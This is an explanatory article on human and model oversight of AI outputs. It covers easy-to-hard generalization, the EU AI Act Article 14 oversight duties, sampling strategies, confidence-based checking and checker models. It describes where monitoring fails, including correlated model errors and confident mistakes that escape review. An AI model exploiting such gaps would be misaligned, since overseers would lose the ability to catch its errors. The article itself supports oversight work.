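If a model's accuracy on hard questions is 50% without training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, easy training achieves 8/10, or 80%, of the gain from hard training. The researchers usually found a share between 70% and 100% on four collections of questions, using six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. But the model in this example still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong after easy training, so a high share doesn't mean that a model is reliable.

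Other results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. They sorted each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. When the gap was wide, it sometimes made a model worse than it was without extra training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), models trained only on chess puzzles that people find easy also did poorly on hard ones.

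The different definitions of difficulty may explain part of this disagreement. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty correlated weakly or not at all with difficulty for models. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics collection, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in another. If many questions that are easy for people are hard for models, training on them already covers much of what is hard for a model, so its success on questions that are hard for people is less surprising. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with a measure based on models' own performance. They also used larger models than Kordi and colleagues did.

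Anyone who relies on this method assumes that the questions people can label call for the skills the model will need on those they can't. If that is wrong for some kind of hard question, people may not notice, because they can't reliably grade the answers. Failures on easy-looking inputs are simpler to correct once found, because people can label similar inputs accurately and developers can add them to the training data.

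### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
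- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop the system.

These requirements do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties that the EU proposed to postpone, and the amendments have since become law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

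Article 14 covers both of an overseer's tasks in general terms, but it doesn't specify how to choose outputs for checking or what share of errors an overseer should catch. A company could provide a stop button and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether its reviewers notice mistakes. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether such measures count as effective oversight. A company could test its reviewers by planting known errors among real outputs, as in *EduPanel*, and counting how many they find. The test should include errors on inputs that look easy, since reviewers may not be looking for those.

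### Random checks

Overseers who don't know where the errors are can split their checks between the outputs that look hardest and the rest. This table compares three ways of using 200 checks on the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors. In the last column, overseers check 100 random outputs from the 200 that look hardest and 100 random outputs from the rest.

| Share of errors among the 200 hardest-looking | Errors in the 200 hardest-looking | Errors in 200 random outputs | Errors in a divided sample |
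|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 20% (no relationship) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 8.1 |

Dividing the checks misses many of the errors that a good guess would find, but it limits the loss from a bad one. It also gives the overseer separate error rates for the two groups, which show whether apparent difficulty is a useful guide. In the first row, the overseer would find about 15 errors in one group and 2 or 3 in the other, so the difference would be clear after one batch. In the last row, the expected counts are about 2 or 3 and 5 or 6, so the overseer would need several batches to rule out chance.

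### Abstention and risk scores

A model could also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, if its wrong answers can be predicted. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence usually separates right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. It estimates that cutting an error rate from 25% to 5% would mean withholding more than half of the right answers. If 75 of 100 answers were right, users would get fewer than 38 of those 75. That may be acceptable for drug doses, but few people would use a general chatbot that declined so often.

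A less costly way to use the same confidence scores is to choose which outputs people check. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, we can use an AUROC to calculate how many of the 200 riskiest outputs in the example are errors.

| How the overseer chooses 200 outputs | AUROC | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 10 |
| People's confidence in GPT-3.5's answers | 0.59 | 15 |
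| GPT-3.5's own confidence | 0.75 | 26 |
| Model confidence at the top of the usual range | 0.85 | 35 |

These are rough estimates, because an AUROC measured on one set of questions may not hold for another, and predictors of failure tend to get worse on unfamiliar tasks. Even in the last row, 15 errors remain among the outputs that the overseer doesn't check. The model is wrong but confident on these, so some random checks are still necessary.

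Models can also tell users how confident they are. Steyvers and colleagues wrote versions of each explanation that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", then analysed only the responses where the wording matched the model's confidence. In these, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. Their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because a non-expert who knows that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know the right one. Stated confidence would still help someone who could pass the question to a specialist.

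### Showing reviewers where a model has failed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of a system, and notes that their early experiences with it strongly affect how they use it later. This fits the mammogram experiment, where the first ten suggestions the radiologists received were all correct. A training session could instead include real failures, particularly on inputs that look easy. People may quickly learn a simple pattern of failures, such as miscounting objects in pictures, but an irregular one would be harder to learn. Any list of failures also needs updating when the model changes.

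General training is a poor substitute, as the consultants' results with GPT-4 suggest. Explanations of individual answers are unreliable too. *AI Consilium* cites two relevant studies. In one, by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In the other, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

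### Using another model as a checker

A second model can check every output, including those for easy-looking inputs that people skip. It may also be able to judge answers to questions too hard for people to label. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studied this with competition mathematics, treating the lowest three of five difficulty levels as easy and the top two as hard. As Kordi and colleagues summarise the results, models trained to write solutions to easy problems did not necessarily do well on harder ones, but models trained to score such solutions could.

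The main weakness of using one model to check another is that models often fail on the same inputs, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*. Suppose the first model makes 50 errors, and the checker approves 30 of them because it would make the same mistakes. It can then catch at most 20, however accurate it is on other outputs. A person might immediately notice many of the remaining 30 if they are mistakes such as miscounted mugs, but only if the system sends some approved outputs to a person. A developer choosing a checker should therefore measure how many of the first model's errors it catches, since a high average score could come entirely from questions that both models get right.
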